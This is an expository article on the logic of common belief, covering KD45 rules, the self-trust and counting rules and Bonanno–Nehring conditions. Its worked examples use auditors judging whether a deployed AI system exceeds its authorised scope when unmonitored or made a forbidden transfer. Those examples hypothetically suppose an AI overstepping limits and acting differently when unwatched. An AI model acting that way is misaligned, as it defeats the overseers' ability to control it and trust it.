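# Common belief among AI agents, auditors and developers about a system's risks

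## What common belief is

A group has common belief in a claim when every member believes it, every member believes that every member believes it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have used the idea since the late 1960s to explain how people act together. It matters for AI oversight because several people, and sometimes several programs, may examine the same AI system and all reach the same verdict, yet have little idea what the others concluded.

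Mutual belief is weaker than common belief. It requires only that every member believe the claim, whatever the members believe about each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she has heard. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives an example where the difference matters in practice. Every driver in a society knows that red means stop and obeys the rule, but a driver still has no reason to feel safe at a crossing unless she also knows that the others know the rule and follow it.

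Not all writers use these words in the same way. For example, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson write "mutual knowledge" for what most authors now call common knowledge, as Sbardolini (2024) points out in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*

### One system and three examiners

In this example, a developer D and two auditors, A and B, examine one deployed AI system. Let r be the claim that the system acts outside its authorised scope when unmonitored. D, A and B may be people, teams or programs. Fagin and colleagues count robots, and even the wires and message buffers of a computer system, as agents, because in their account an outside observer ascribes knowledge to an agent based on the information it has. In this sense, an auditing program can believe r even if it could not report that belief when asked.

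Formal definitions of belief usually start from the states an agent considers possible. A possible state is one complete way things might be, including who has seen what and whether r is true. Each agent has an accessibility relation, a set of links from each state to the states the agent considers possible there. An agent believes a claim at a state if the claim is true at every state the agent considers possible there, so an agent believes more when it considers fewer states possible. Bel(i, φ) means that agent i believes the claim φ.

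An example with three states shows how D and A can agree about r without having common belief. In s1, r holds, the log of the system's actions is incriminating, and both D and A have read it. State s2 is the same except that only D has read the log. In s3, r is false, the log contains nothing incriminating, and A has not read it. D has the log in every state and can therefore tell s3 from the other two, but cannot tell s1 from s2 because D does not know whether A has read the log. A knows whether A has read the log, so A can tell s1 from the other two, but cannot tell s2 from s3 without having read it.

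| Actual state | Is r true? | D considers possible | A considers possible | Does D believe r? | Does A believe r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | s1, s2 | s1 | yes | yes |
| s2 | yes | s1, s2 | s2, s3 | yes | no |
| s3 | no | s3 | s2, s3 | no | no |

Let s1 be the actual state. D considers s1 and s2 possible, and r is true in both, so D believes r. A considers only s1 possible and believes r too. Therefore r is a mutual belief between D and A. But A does not believe r in s2, which D considers possible, so D does not believe that A believes r.

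The gap is only on D's side. A considers only s1 possible, so A believes that D believes r and also believes, correctly, that D is unsure about A. Neither has made a mistake. D just hasn't found out whether A opened a file.

The model has the same structure as the first worked example in Fagin and colleagues, where the claim is that the sun is shining in San Francisco.

### From "everyone believes" to "it is common belief"

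E φ means that everyone in the group believes φ. For the group of D and A, E r means that D believes r and A believes r. EE r means that each of them believes E r, and EEE r means that each of them believes EE r. At s1, E r is true, but EE r is false because D does not believe that A believes r. Common belief in r, written C r, requires every item on the infinite list E r, EE r, EEE r and so on to be true. Lederman defines common belief this way in *Uncommon Knowledge*.

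Stopping the list early would give a different notion, since any level can hold while the next one fails. Suppose a colleague may have told D that A has read the log, and A has no idea whether that conversation took place. Call the state in which it did s0, and keep s1 as the state in which both have read the log but nobody has told D that A has. At s0, D considers only s0 possible, while A considers both s0 and s1 possible. Both believe r at s0, and each believes that the other believes it, so EE r is true. EEE r is false, because A considers s1 possible and in s1 D does not believe that A believes r. The colleague's remark makes EEE r the first level to fail instead of EE r, and neither D nor A would notice that failure without some effort.

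Nobody could check an endless list item by item. Fortunately the links allow a shorter test. Start at the actual state and follow any agent's link to a state, then any agent's link from there, for as many steps as you like, changing agents freely along the way. The claim is common belief if it is true at every state that such a chain can reach. From s1 in the three-state model, one chain runs:

s1 → (D's link) → s2 → (A's link) → s3

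At s3, r is false, so r is not common belief at s1. In words, D considers it possible that A considers it possible that the system keeps to its scope.

The test and the list agree because each E on the list corresponds to one step along the chain. E r holds when r is true everywhere one step away. EE r holds when E r is true everywhere one step away, so r is true everywhere two steps away, and so on for each further E. Fagin and colleagues prove the equivalence for links of any kind, so it covers belief as well as knowledge. Their definition requires a chain to have at least one step. The actual state therefore counts only if some chain leads back to it, which means a group can have common belief in something false.

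Common belief can also be defined without the list. A claim is common belief in a group if everyone believes it and believes that it is common belief. Sbardolini compares this apparently circular definition to the definition of a natural number as either 0 or the successor of a natural number, which finite minds handle without trouble. He uses the recursive form for common knowledge to answer the objection that people would need to make infinitely many checks before they could have it.

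Adding auditor B to the group can add chains but cannot remove any. A chain through D and A alone already ends at a state where r is false, so r cannot be common belief among D, A and B, whatever B has read.

Chains from s1 reach all three states, so any claim true in all three is still common belief at s1. One such claim is that D has settled whether r is true, since D believes r in s1 and s2 and believes that r is false in s3. D and A nevertheless lack common belief in the answer. In s2, A is sure that the developer knows whether the system misbehaves but cannot tell whether it does, a position real auditors may recognise.

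A model builder can also create common belief by accident. In all three states, anyone who reads the incriminating log comes to believe r. If B suspects that A only skimmed the log or thought it was forged, the builder has to add states for those possibilities. Until then, it is common belief by construction that A reads the log carefully.

### The rules of individual belief

So far the links could have been of any kind. The standard logic of individual belief, KD45, restricts them, and each character in its name stands for one rule. (The D is a traditional label and has nothing to do with the developer.)

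| Rule | In words | In symbols | What it requires of the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Whoever believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, believes ψ | Bel(i, φ) ∧ Bel(i, φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ Bel(i, ψ) | Nothing |
| D | Nobody believes a contradiction | ¬Bel(i, false) | Serial: at least one link leaves every state |
| 4 | Whoever believes φ believes that they believe it | Bel(i, φ) ⇒ Bel(i, Bel(i, φ)) | Transitive: if s links to t and t links to u, then s links to u |
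| 5 | Whoever does not believe φ believes that they do not | ¬Bel(i, φ) ⇒ Bel(i, ¬Bel(i, φ)) | Euclidean: if s links to t and also to u, then t links to u |

The rest of the system is ordinary propositional logic and a rule that every agent believes every logical truth. Fagin and colleagues show that the formulas provable in this system are exactly those that hold in every model whose links are serial, transitive and Euclidean.

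Rule 5, negative introspection, is the least obvious of the four, and A's position at s2 shows how it works. A's links from s2 lead to s2 and s3. Since r is false at s3, A does not believe r at s2. A's links from s3 also lead to s3, so A does not believe r there either. A therefore fails to believe r in every state A considers possible at s2, which means A believes that A does not believe r. The Euclidean property guarantees this in general, because if an agent's links lead to a state where φ is false, the agent's links from every state it considers possible also lead there.

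For one agent, the conditions mean that the agent has a non-empty set of candidate states and, in each of those states, considers that same set possible. The actual state may lie outside the set.

These rules describe a very capable reasoner. Under rule K, an agent who believes what the log records, and believes that the record implies r, already believes r. A human auditor may have both the log and the statement of authorised scope open and never connect them, but the models cannot represent that kind of failure. Philosophers have objected more to rule 5, mainly as a rule for knowledge. It fits badly with someone to whom r has never occurred, because that person does not believe r but has no belief about not believing it either. Dropping the rule does not solve this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers first hoped that models without negative introspection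 would capture unawareness, but Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that standard models cannot do so.

### Knowledge, belief and what a group could pool

Knowledge follows a rule that KD45 leaves out: if i knows φ, then φ is true. Under this rule every state links to itself, so an agent never excludes the actual state. Fagin and colleagues illustrate the difference with Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. The son is drug-free in every state that Fred considers possible. Fred may say he knows that his son is drug-free, but if the son does take drugs, Fred only believes it. A developer who refuses to consider it possible that the system misbehaves may likewise satisfy all four rules of KD45 while being wrong about r.

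In the three-state model, every state links to itself for both agents, so D and A never believe anything false, and "believes" could be replaced with "knows" throughout. Common knowledge therefore also fails at s1. Common knowledge has the same unlimited structure as common belief, but it consists of knowledge, so the claim must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* apply this distinction to a public announcement, which can give its hearers at most common belief unless the speaker is telling the truth.

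Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group would know if they pooled everything each of them knows. The pooled knowledge leaves possible only the states that every member considers possible. At s2, D considers s1 and s2 possible and A considers s2 and s3 possible, so only s2 remains. D and A therefore have distributed knowledge that r is true and that A has not read the log. Neither knows both facts alone, because D does not know whether A has read the log and A does not know whether r is true.

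A group can even have distributed knowledge of r while no member believes r. Suppose A knows that either the system or a maintenance script made a forbidden transfer while monitoring was off, and B knows that the script was not running. Together, these facts imply that the system made the transfer, but neither A nor B can conclude this alone.

Pooled beliefs can contradict each other, unlike pooled knowledge. When people pool what they know, the actual state always remains possible. But if D considers only states where r is true and B considers only states where r is false, pooling their beliefs leaves no possible state.

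Fagin and colleagues place common knowledge and distributed knowledge at opposite ends of a scale. They report the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of common knowledge as what "any fool" knows, and suggest that distributed knowledge is what a wise man would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. A shared archive of everything D, A and B have collected may be enough to establish r, but the archive could exist for months before any two of them held a common belief about it.

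### Where the idea came from

Four authors worked out the concept within about a decade. Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, published in 1969. Also in 1969, the philosopher David Lewis published *Convention*, the first full philosophical account. Lewis wanted to explain how a convention can hold without an explicit agreement, and he argued that people follow one because of what they commonly know about each other's preferences. In 1972 Stephen Schiffer gave his own definition by building the chain of "i knows that j knows that k knows" in the notation of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. The economist Robert Aumann gave another in 1976. He grouped the states an agent cannot tell apart into cells, and obtained a test for common knowledge that amounts to following chains from cell to cell. He used it to prove a theorem about when people's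 probability estimates must agree.

This chronology comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose authors thank three colleagues for drawing their attention to Friedell.

Lewis introduced the technical term "common knowledge" for something closer to common belief. His analysis concerns what people have reason to believe, whether or not they actually believe it. This let him keep the endless hierarchy without assuming that anyone thinks all of it through, and he gave a short set of conditions from which the hierarchy follows. He later called the term "unfortunate" because nothing in his conditions ensures that what people commonly "know" is true.

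### Why a joint decision may need more than mutual belief

A decision to pause a system together may depend on what each party expects of the others. Suppose D will pause only if D believes that A will support the pause, and A will support it only if A believes that D will go ahead. D then has to consider what A believes about D, and what A believes D believes about A. Sbardolini describes the same regress for two partners, neither of whom wants to arrive alone at a meeting place. Michael Chwe's model of revolt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents in detail, shows how mutual knowledge can be insufficient for joint action. Each of four people will join if at least three take part, and each knows whether their own contacts are willing, but not whether anyone else is. If they stand in a square and talk only to their two neighbours, everyone knows that at least three people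 are willing, and still nobody joins. Person 1 cannot rule out that person 3, in the opposite corner, is unwilling. In that case person 2, who knows nothing about person 4, would not risk joining, and so person 1 does not risk it either. If three of the four all talk to one another, those three can act, because their willingness is common knowledge among them. Auditors who each privately favour a pause could be in the same position as the four people in the square. What a party loses by pausing alone also matters. Sbardolini resists the general claim that coordination requires common knowledge. He accepts that much coordination depends on publicly available information, but thinks it takes a further argument to show that it requires an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

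## The rules that common belief keeps, loses and gains

A group's common belief need not follow all the rules that its members' beliefs follow, although people often talk about a group as if it were one believer ("the auditors think the system is safe"). If D, A and B each satisfy the four rules of KD45, their common belief is guaranteed to satisfy all of them except negative introspection. Common knowledge, by contrast, obeys the strongest standard rules whenever each member's knowledge does. A full account of what replaces negative introspection for common belief appeared only in 2025.

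By the chain test, C works like the belief of one imaginary agent whose links are the chains. A rule therefore holds for C if the chains have the shape that the rule requires. Rule K requires no particular shape, so it holds for C.

Common belief also keeps consistency (rule D). If φ and ¬φ were both common belief, A would believe both, which rule D forbids. In terms of links, A has at least one link from every state, so at least one chain starts at every state.

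Common belief keeps positive introspection (rule 4) for a different reason. Suppose C φ is true at s, so φ is true at every state that a chain from s reaches, and let t be any of those states. A chain from s to t followed by a chain from t is itself a chain from s, so φ is also true at every state that a chain from t reaches. C φ is therefore true at t, and since t was any reachable state, CC φ is true at s. The argument doesn't use rule 4 for individuals. C φ already includes "A believes that A believes φ", so when a group has a common belief, each member believes that they hold it, even if members usually lack such introspection.

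### Why negative introspection fails

*Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1998) describes a philosopher who knows that his name is spelt Rabinowicz. A second person believes that it is spelt Rabinowizc, and that this spelling is common belief between them.

The story could involve two auditors, A and B. In state α, the deployed system's log is incriminating, and A has read it. B has read only a clean summary, believes it is complete, and assumes that A has drawn the same conclusion from the same material. A knows all this about B. In state β, the situation B imagines, the log is clean, r is false, and both auditors believe r is false.

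| Actual state | Is r true? | A considers possible | B considers possible | Is ¬r common belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | yes | α | β | no |
| β | no | β | β | yes |

At α, the auditors do not commonly believe ¬r, because A believes r. B considers only β possible, and ¬r is common belief at β because every chain from β stays there. B therefore believes at α that ¬r is common belief. So the auditors do not commonly believe that ¬r is not common belief, as negative introspection would require, and the group lacks that property.

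Both auditors obey all four KD45 rules in this model. A's links lead from each state to itself and B's links all lead to β, so both sets of links are serial, transitive and Euclidean. The chains of links are not Euclidean, because they lead from α to both α and β but never from β back to α. Negative introspection for C therefore cannot be derived from the individual rules. *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1999) uses the same two states to show this.

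B has the same beliefs in both states. That is enough for B to report correctly on what B believes, but whether ¬r is common belief also depends on A, and in α B is wrong about A. Bonanno and Nehring also show that in β, where B is right about everything, the auditors commonly believe ¬r but do not commonly know that they do, because for all B knows the actual state might be α. They prove that negative introspection holds for common belief only if no member is ever mistaken about what is common belief.

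### What is left of negative introspection

Each agent still follows rule 5, and part of the rule also holds for the group. Suppose A has a link from s to t. The Euclidean property applies to any two of A's links from s, including this link counted twice, so A also has a link from t to itself. The same holds for every other agent. Every chain ends with some agent's link, so every state that a chain reaches has a link to itself.

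Now suppose that C φ is true at some reachable state t. The loop is a chain from t to t, so φ must be true at t. This means that C φ ⇒ φ is true at every state that a chain can reach, which is exactly the test for common belief:

C(C φ ⇒ φ)

Under the self-trust rule, the group commonly believes that whatever it commonly believes is true. The actual state may be an exception to this belief, so a group can satisfy the rule while its common belief is false.

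In a joint review, the rule means that B cannot consider it possible that A, B and D share a false common belief, though B may consider it possible that A or D is wrong about the system. B would share that common belief, and a KD45 agent is certain of everything it believes. A reviewer who says "we could all be wrong about this" therefore does not believe the verdict in the sense these models require.

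K, D and 4 alone do not imply the self-trust rule. Suppose there are three states x, y and z, and both auditors have links from x to y and z, from y to z, and from z to itself. These links are serial and transitive, so the auditors' beliefs satisfy K, D and 4, and so does their common belief. Let φ be true only at z. At y, φ is common belief but false, and x links to y, so C(C φ ⇒ φ) is false at x. The links are not Euclidean, because x links to y but y does not link to itself.

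The logician Thomas Ågotnes reports that he learned of the self-trust rule from Hans van Ditmarsch, who knew it from Andreas Herzig, who knew it from Bonanno. In *Common Belief Revisited* (2025), Ågotnes examines whether KD4 and this rule together cover everything that holds for common belief. Herzig had raised the question and conjectured that they do. According to van Ditmarsch, Herzig called this the most important open problem in epistemic logic.

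### A rule that depends on the size of the group

A further rule holds, and its content depends on how many members the group has. A claim φ is open for the group, written Open(φ), if its denial is not common belief (¬C¬φ). A claim is open when some chain leads from the actual state to a state where the claim is true.

Suppose the group consists of two auditors, A and B, and a forbidden transfer has occurred. Three explanations are open: the deployed system did it (φ1), a maintenance script did it (φ2), or a human operator did it (φ3). Each explanation has a chain leading to a state where it is true, and each chain begins with a link that belongs to A or B. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two of the three chains begin with links that belong to the same auditor.

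Say that A's links begin the chains for φ1 and φ2, and that they lead to t1 and t2. Since A's links are Euclidean, t1 links to t2 and also to itself. From t1 you can follow the rest of the chain for φ1, or use the loop if that chain has already ended. You can also step across to t2 and follow the rest of the chain for φ2. Both explanations are therefore open at t1, which is one step from the actual state. For two agents and three claims the rule is:

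Open(φ1) ∧ Open(φ2) ∧ Open(φ3) ⇒ Open( (Open(φ1) ∧ Open(φ2)) ∨ (Open(φ1) ∧ Open(φ3)) ∨ (Open(φ2) ∧ Open(φ3)) )

So if three claims are open for a pair of agents, the claim that some two of the three are open together is also open for that pair. The same argument works for n agents with n + 1 claims.

When D joins the group, chains can begin with three different members' links, and the argument for three claims no longer works. Suppose D is certain that the script made the transfer, A that the system did, and B that the operator did, and each is certain that the other two agree with them. All three explanations are open for the group. But a chain that begins with D's link leads to a state where everyone believes the script did it, and stays there. Chains that begin with A's or B's link likewise stay in a state where everyone believes that examiner's explanation. No reachable state leaves two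 explanations open, although all three examiners obey KD45. Their group satisfies only the weaker rule for four claims.

Ågotnes also gives the counting rule in an equivalent form without "open". For any three claims and any group of two, if the group commonly believes that every pair of the claims includes at least one that is common belief, then at least one of the three is in fact common belief. D, A and B break this version as well, with the claims "the system didn't do it", "the script didn't do it" and "the operator didn't do it". Each examiner believes that two of these denials are common belief, but none of the three is. Someone who knew only what is and isn't common belief in the group, and nothing about any individual, could infer from this pattern that the group has at least three members.

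This example also disproves Herzig's conjecture for pairs. K, D, 4 and the self-trust rule all hold for D, A and B, but the two-agent counting rule does not, so it doesn't follow from those rules. Since the counting rule is true of every pair, the conjectured list is incomplete.

### The complete list

Ågotnes proves that, for any fixed number n ≥ 2 of KD45 agents, the following rules yield every formula about the whole group's common belief that is true in all models. The system also includes ordinary propositional logic and a rule that every provable claim is common belief.

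| Rule for C | In symbols | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| K | C φ ∧ C(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ C ψ | Kept |
| Consistency (D) | ¬C(false) | Kept |
| Positive introspection (4) | C φ ⇒ CC φ | Kept |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬C φ ⇒ C¬C φ | Lost |
| Self-trust | C(C φ ⇒ φ) | Remains from rule 5 |
| Counting, for n agents | If n + 1 claims are open, it is open that some two of them are open together | Remains from rule 5 |

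Common belief "gains" the last two rules only by comparison with KD4. Individual belief obeys both, since both follow from rule 5.

Completeness proofs of this kind take a formula that the rules do not refute and build a model in which it is true at some state. Ågotnes uses a standard construction to get a model with a single set of arrows, which stand for the chains behind C. He then has to divide those arrows among agents who each obey KD45. Some arrows represent chains through several agents and so belong to no single agent. And if one agent is given two arrows from the same state, their targets must link to each other, which may create chains that make the formula false.

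With two agents, he avoids this problem by alternating between them. Suppose one of A's links reaches a state with k arrows leading onward. He replaces that state with k copies, adds links for A from every copy to every other, and gives each copy one onward arrow, which belongs to B. He then does the same to the state at the end of each arrow, with A and B exchanged, and continues down the tree. A's link now leads to all the copies, and B's arrows lead from them to everywhere the original arrows did, so the same claims are common belief as before. Because no copy has two onward arrows, the Euclidean property forces no unwanted links. The copies all have loops, so this step works only where the original state had one. The self-trust rule guarantees a loop at every state except possibly the initial one.

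Ågotnes uses the counting rule at the initial state. A formula has finite length, so it requires only finitely many claims to be open, and only finitely many arrows from the initial state matter. If three or more of their targets remain, the counting rule guarantees a state that leads to two of them, and he replaces those two with that state. He repeats this until two targets are left, one for A and one for B. With n agents, he stops at n targets.

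Herzig's conjecture is right if the number of agents may be any finite number. No particular counting rule then holds in every model, and KD4 with the self-trust rule is complete. The same is true for models with countably infinitely many agents. If individuals obey K45, which allows inconsistent beliefs, the group's list only loses D. Ågotnes states these results but omits the detailed proofs for lack of space. His theorem does not extend to a "group" of one, where common belief is just that member's own belief. The two remaining rules do not together imply rule 5, which that belief obeys in full.

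Some authors define C so that the actual state always counts as reachable (the "reflexive" closure of the links). C φ then implies φ, both remaining rules follow, and common belief obeys S4, the logic that consists of K, rule 4 and the truth rule. That logic is simpler, but it rules out false common belief by definition, so it poorly suits a group of auditors who may all have missed something.

### How much depends on the members' introspection

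The self-trust and counting rules both depend on rule 5 for individuals, which philosophers have disputed, but for many purposes the dispute does not matter. In *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019) consider formulas that never place an agent's belief directly inside another belief of the same agent. These include "A believes that B believes that A believes r" but not "A believes that A believes r". They prove that adding rules 4 and 5 to K, or to K and D, yields no new theorems of this kind. The result covers much practical reasoning about other people, including the puzzle of the muddy children, who work out whether their own foreheads are dirty from what the other children do.

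The dispute over introspection matters again once common belief is included, because common belief's endless list contains formulas of the excluded kind. Ding and colleagues give an example that depends on rule 5. Suppose A considers it possible that r is true and possible that r is false. With rule 5, it must be open for the group that r is true while ¬r is still open, because A has a link to a state where r is true and, from there, a link to a state where r is false. Without rule 5, this conclusion could fail, because A could be undecided between two states in each of which everyone has settled whether r is true. A model of a joint audit that includes C therefore has to address introspection.

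### Defining common belief through individual beliefs

Ågotnes's rules describe C without mentioning any individual member, so they cannot express "B believes that ¬r is common belief", which is B's mistake at α. Older systems also have symbols for individual belief and define C in terms of them. The definition cannot include the whole infinite list of nested beliefs, because formulas are finite. *Common belief in monotonic epistemic logic* (1996) concludes that a logic with only finite conjunctions cannot express the full content of common belief.

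The older systems start instead from the circular definition of common belief, which in symbols gives the fixed-point axiom:

C φ ⇒ E(φ ∧ C φ)

This axiom alone does not fully determine what C means. It would hold even if C φ were always false, since a false claim implies anything. The systems therefore add an induction rule. If ψ ⇒ E(φ ∧ ψ) is provable, then so is ψ ⇒ C φ. So if a condition ψ guarantees that everyone believes both φ and ψ, it also guarantees common belief in φ.

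Positive introspection has a one-line proof in such a system. The fixed-point axiom gives C φ ⇒ E(C φ), and the induction rule, with C φ in both places, then gives C φ ⇒ CC φ.

The self-trust rule, C(C φ ⇒ φ), takes a few more steps to prove. Each member i believes the conditional "if i believes φ, then φ". If i believes φ, then i believes the conditional by rule K. If i does not believe φ, then i believes that i doesn't, by rule 5, and so again believes the conditional. Common belief in φ implies that i believes φ, so i also believes C φ ⇒ φ. This argument applies to every member, so E(C φ ⇒ φ) is provable. The induction rule, with any logical truth as ψ, then gives C(C φ ⇒ φ).

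Induction can also take the form of an axiom. Bonanno (1996), in *On the Logic of Common Belief*, gives a system whose only rules of inference are modus ponens (from φ and φ ⇒ ψ, infer ψ) and the rule that agents believe, and commonly believe, whatever is provable. Bonanno and Nehring, in *Varieties of Interpersonal Compatibility of Beliefs*, write the induction axiom as:

C(φ ⇒ E φ) ⇒ (E φ ⇒ C φ)

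Ågotnes traces axioms of this type to Daniel Lehmann's 1984 work. The version for common knowledge, which Herzig and Perrotin quote, ends in φ ⇒ C φ instead of E φ ⇒ C φ. The difference matters when beliefs can be false. Suppose r is true, but D, A and B commonly believe ¬r. Then r is false at every reachable state, so r ⇒ E r is true at all of them and is common belief. Since r is true, the knowledge version would then imply that r is common belief, although nobody believes r. The belief version doesn't imply this, because it requires E r, which is false.

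*Belief closure* (Lismont and Mongin, 1995) expresses the same circular idea in terms of states. It calls a proposition belief-closed if everybody believes it wherever it is true. A claim is common belief at a state if everybody there believes a belief-closed proposition that implies it. In the two-state example, "the actual state is β" is belief-closed, because both auditors believe it at β. It implies ¬r, so ¬r is common belief at β. At α, A does not believe this proposition, and the only belief-closed proposition that both auditors believe is the trivial one that the state is α or β, which implies only what holds in both states.

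Bonanno and Nehring report that the older axioms are complete once the KD45 rules for individual belief are added. Every instance of the self-trust and counting rules was therefore provable long before Ågotnes wrote. But those systems combined the rules for C with the rules for individual belief, so nobody could tell from them which rules C obeyed by itself.

The older systems also work for less capable reasoners than KD45 describes. A survey by Lismont and Mongin concludes that the axioms for C require only monotonicity of individuals, which means that anyone who believes a claim also believes whatever it logically implies. Another paper, Lismont and Mongin (1994), requires an agent to draw an inference only when the premise and conclusion are logically equivalent or the premise is common belief. Under this weaker requirement, an auditor who has privately read the log and the statement of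 scope may fail to connect them. But if their combined content is common belief, the auditor has to believe what it implies.

### What it costs to compute

According to the survey by Lismont and Mongin, a computer can decide whether a formula with C in it is provable in the systems the survey covers, despite the endless list. Checking C r in a given finite model takes little computation, since a program only has to run the chain test. Testing whether a set of assumptions about several agents is coherent is much harder, because the program must find out whether a formula could be true in at least one model.

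Lorini and Rapion (2022), in *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective*, analyze how hard this second task is. For individual beliefs alone, the task is in PSPACE, meaning the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula. With standard common belief and at least two agents, it becomes EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed in the worst cases grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Individual beliefs in their logic obey only rule K, or K and the truth rule, so these results do not directly cover KD45.

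They also show that no finite set of beliefs about beliefs can replace C. The claim that p is not common belief is consistent with any finite number of claims of the form "A believes that B believes that ... p", but not with the full set of such claims, which includes every finite length.

Lorini and Rapion propose a simpler notion, explicit common belief. Each agent has a belief base, which is a stored list of sentences, and considers possible exactly those states in the model where all of its stored sentences are true. A group has explicit common belief in a claim r if every member's base contains both r and the sentence "the group has explicit common belief in r". These two entries are enough to produce every level of the standard list. If member A has stored the second sentence, it is true in every state that A considers possible, so in each of those states member B has stored both sentences,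 and the same reasoning then applies to B.

Testing formulas that contain explicit common belief stays within PSPACE. Lorini and Rapion apply the notion to two robots that meet at a narrow passage and collide unless both keep to the right or both keep to the left. Suppose the robots have explicit common belief that both are obedient and that each obeys an obligation if it believes the other is obedient too. They then have common belief in the standard sense that, if each has stored an obligation to keep to one side, both will do so.

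Explicit common belief is also harder to obtain, since it covers only what the members have stored. Suppose D, A and B have each recorded two entries, one stating what the log contains and the other stating that this content implies r, and have also recorded that they share both. They then have standard common belief in r, but they don't have explicit common belief in r until each of them also records r and the sentence that they share it.

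## How a group can be wrong together

The rules for common belief allow a group to commonly believe something false. One could add a rule that whatever anyone believes is true. For a single agent, this rule only requires the agent's beliefs to match the facts. In a group, it also limits what members can believe about each other. If A believes that B believes r, then A must believe r too.

This follows in a few steps. Under the added rule, if B believes r, then r is true. Agents believe every rule of the system, so A believes "if B believes r, then r". If A also believes that B believes r, rule K makes A believe r. In general:

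Bel(i, Bel(j, φ)) ⇒ Bel(i, φ)

Bonanno and Nehring explain that the rule is so strong in a group because it makes everyone take everyone else's accuracy for granted. An auditor who followed the rule could never think that the developer had made a mistake, even though auditors are supposed to look for such mistakes.

### Three weaker conditions

Bonanno and Nehring therefore study weaker conditions, using models in which each agent has both knowledge and belief. An agent's evidence rules out some states, and the agent knows whatever is true in all the remaining states. It considers only some of the remaining states possible, and it believes whatever is true in all of those. It therefore believes everything it knows and may believe more. It also always knows what it believes.

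Under intersubjective caution, an agent believes that a claim is common belief only if the agent knows that it is. B violates this condition in the two-state example, where A has read the incriminating log and B has read only a clean summary. B believes that ¬r is common belief, but the summary does not rule out the state in which A has read the log and believes r. A cautious B could still wrongly believe that the system keeps to its scope, but could not believe that this was common belief without conclusive evidence.

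Truth of common belief is the condition that everything commonly believed is true. Under this condition, if D, A and B commonly believe that the log is complete, then it is complete, although each of them may be wrong about other things. The condition requires a chain of links from the actual state back to itself. One examiner with no false beliefs is enough, because that examiner considers the actual state possible. In the two-state example, A has no false beliefs, so the condition holds even though B is wrong about both the system and A.

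Qualitative agreement concerns disagreements that the whole group recognises. A group has common belief in no error if its members commonly believe that none of them has any false belief. Qualitative agreement requires only that the group not commonly believe that it lacks this common belief.

Two auditors can violate qualitative agreement even if neither reasons badly. Suppose auditor A runs a check on the system and believes r if the check raises an alarm and ¬r if it does not. Auditor B is certain that r is false but does not know what A's check found.

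| Actual state | Is r true? | A considers possible | B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | yes | correct alarm | false alarm, no alarm |
| False alarm | no | correct alarm | false alarm, no alarm |
| No alarm | no | no alarm | false alarm, no alarm |

In every state, A is certain that there has been no false alarm, while B thinks that there may have been one. This difference is common belief, and it makes possible a bet that both expect to profit from. B agrees to pay A $1,000 if there was no false alarm, and A agrees to pay B $100,000 if there was one. A is certain of winning $1,000. If B puts the chance of a false alarm at 10%, B expects to gain $9,100 on average. Both would willingly double the stakes more than once.

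Bonanno and Nehring show in *Assessing the Truth Axiom under Incomplete Information* that, for moderately risk-averse agents, the expected gains from bets of this kind have an upper limit exactly when qualitative agreement holds. In the two-state example, A and B also disagree about r, but B believes that A agrees with B. So they have no common belief that both would accept a bet on r, and qualitative agreement holds.

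### What follows from the conditions

Four theorems connect these conditions to the logic of the group. In the table, "caution" means that every member is cautious, and "openness" means that whenever something is common belief, it is common knowledge that it is common belief.

| Theorem | Assumption | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common knowledge of caution | Common knowledge that common belief obeys negative introspection; also, common knowledge of openness |
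| 2 | Common knowledge of caution, and common knowledge that only true claims are common belief | Common knowledge that common belief and common knowledge coincide |
| 3 | Qualitative agreement, and common knowledge of caution | Common belief in no error, and common knowledge of openness |
| 4 | Qualitative agreement, common knowledge of caution, and common knowledge that only true claims are common belief | Common knowledge that no member has any false belief |

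Theorem 1 gives a condition that restores negative introspection. Suppose ¬r is common belief in a group whose caution is common knowledge. Each member believes that ¬r is common belief and, being cautious, therefore knows it. So ¬r is common belief in every state that some member cannot rule out. Repeating the argument in each of those states shows that the group commonly knows that ¬r is common belief.

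Bonanno and Nehring (1995), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief*, had already found a condition equivalent to negative introspection that does not mention knowledge. The condition is that if any member believes a claim is common belief, no member believes the claim is false. The two-state example breaks this condition because B believes that ¬r is common belief while A believes r. Negative introspection still holds when the disagreement is open, meaning that A is certain of r, B is certain of ¬r, and both positions are common belief.

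Theorem 2 relies mainly on openness, which means that if a claim is common belief, the group commonly knows that it is. If the group also commonly knows that its common beliefs are true, it commonly knows the claim. The alarm example satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A and B each believe things they do not know, but only claims true in all three states are common belief, and those claims are also common knowledge.

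In the proof of Theorem 3, qualitative agreement implies that the group has common belief in no error in at least one reachable state. Openness implies that the group commonly knows in that state that it has this common belief. Common knowledge is the same in any two states connected by a chain of "cannot rule out" links, so the group also has common belief in no error in the actual state.

Under the assumptions of Theorem 4, every member knows whatever they believe, so no auditor in the group can hold an opinion that goes beyond the evidence. Theorem 3 gives common belief in no error, and Theorem 2 turns it into common knowledge. If A believes r, then A knows that A believes r and that A's beliefs are true, so A knows r.

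### The least plausible condition

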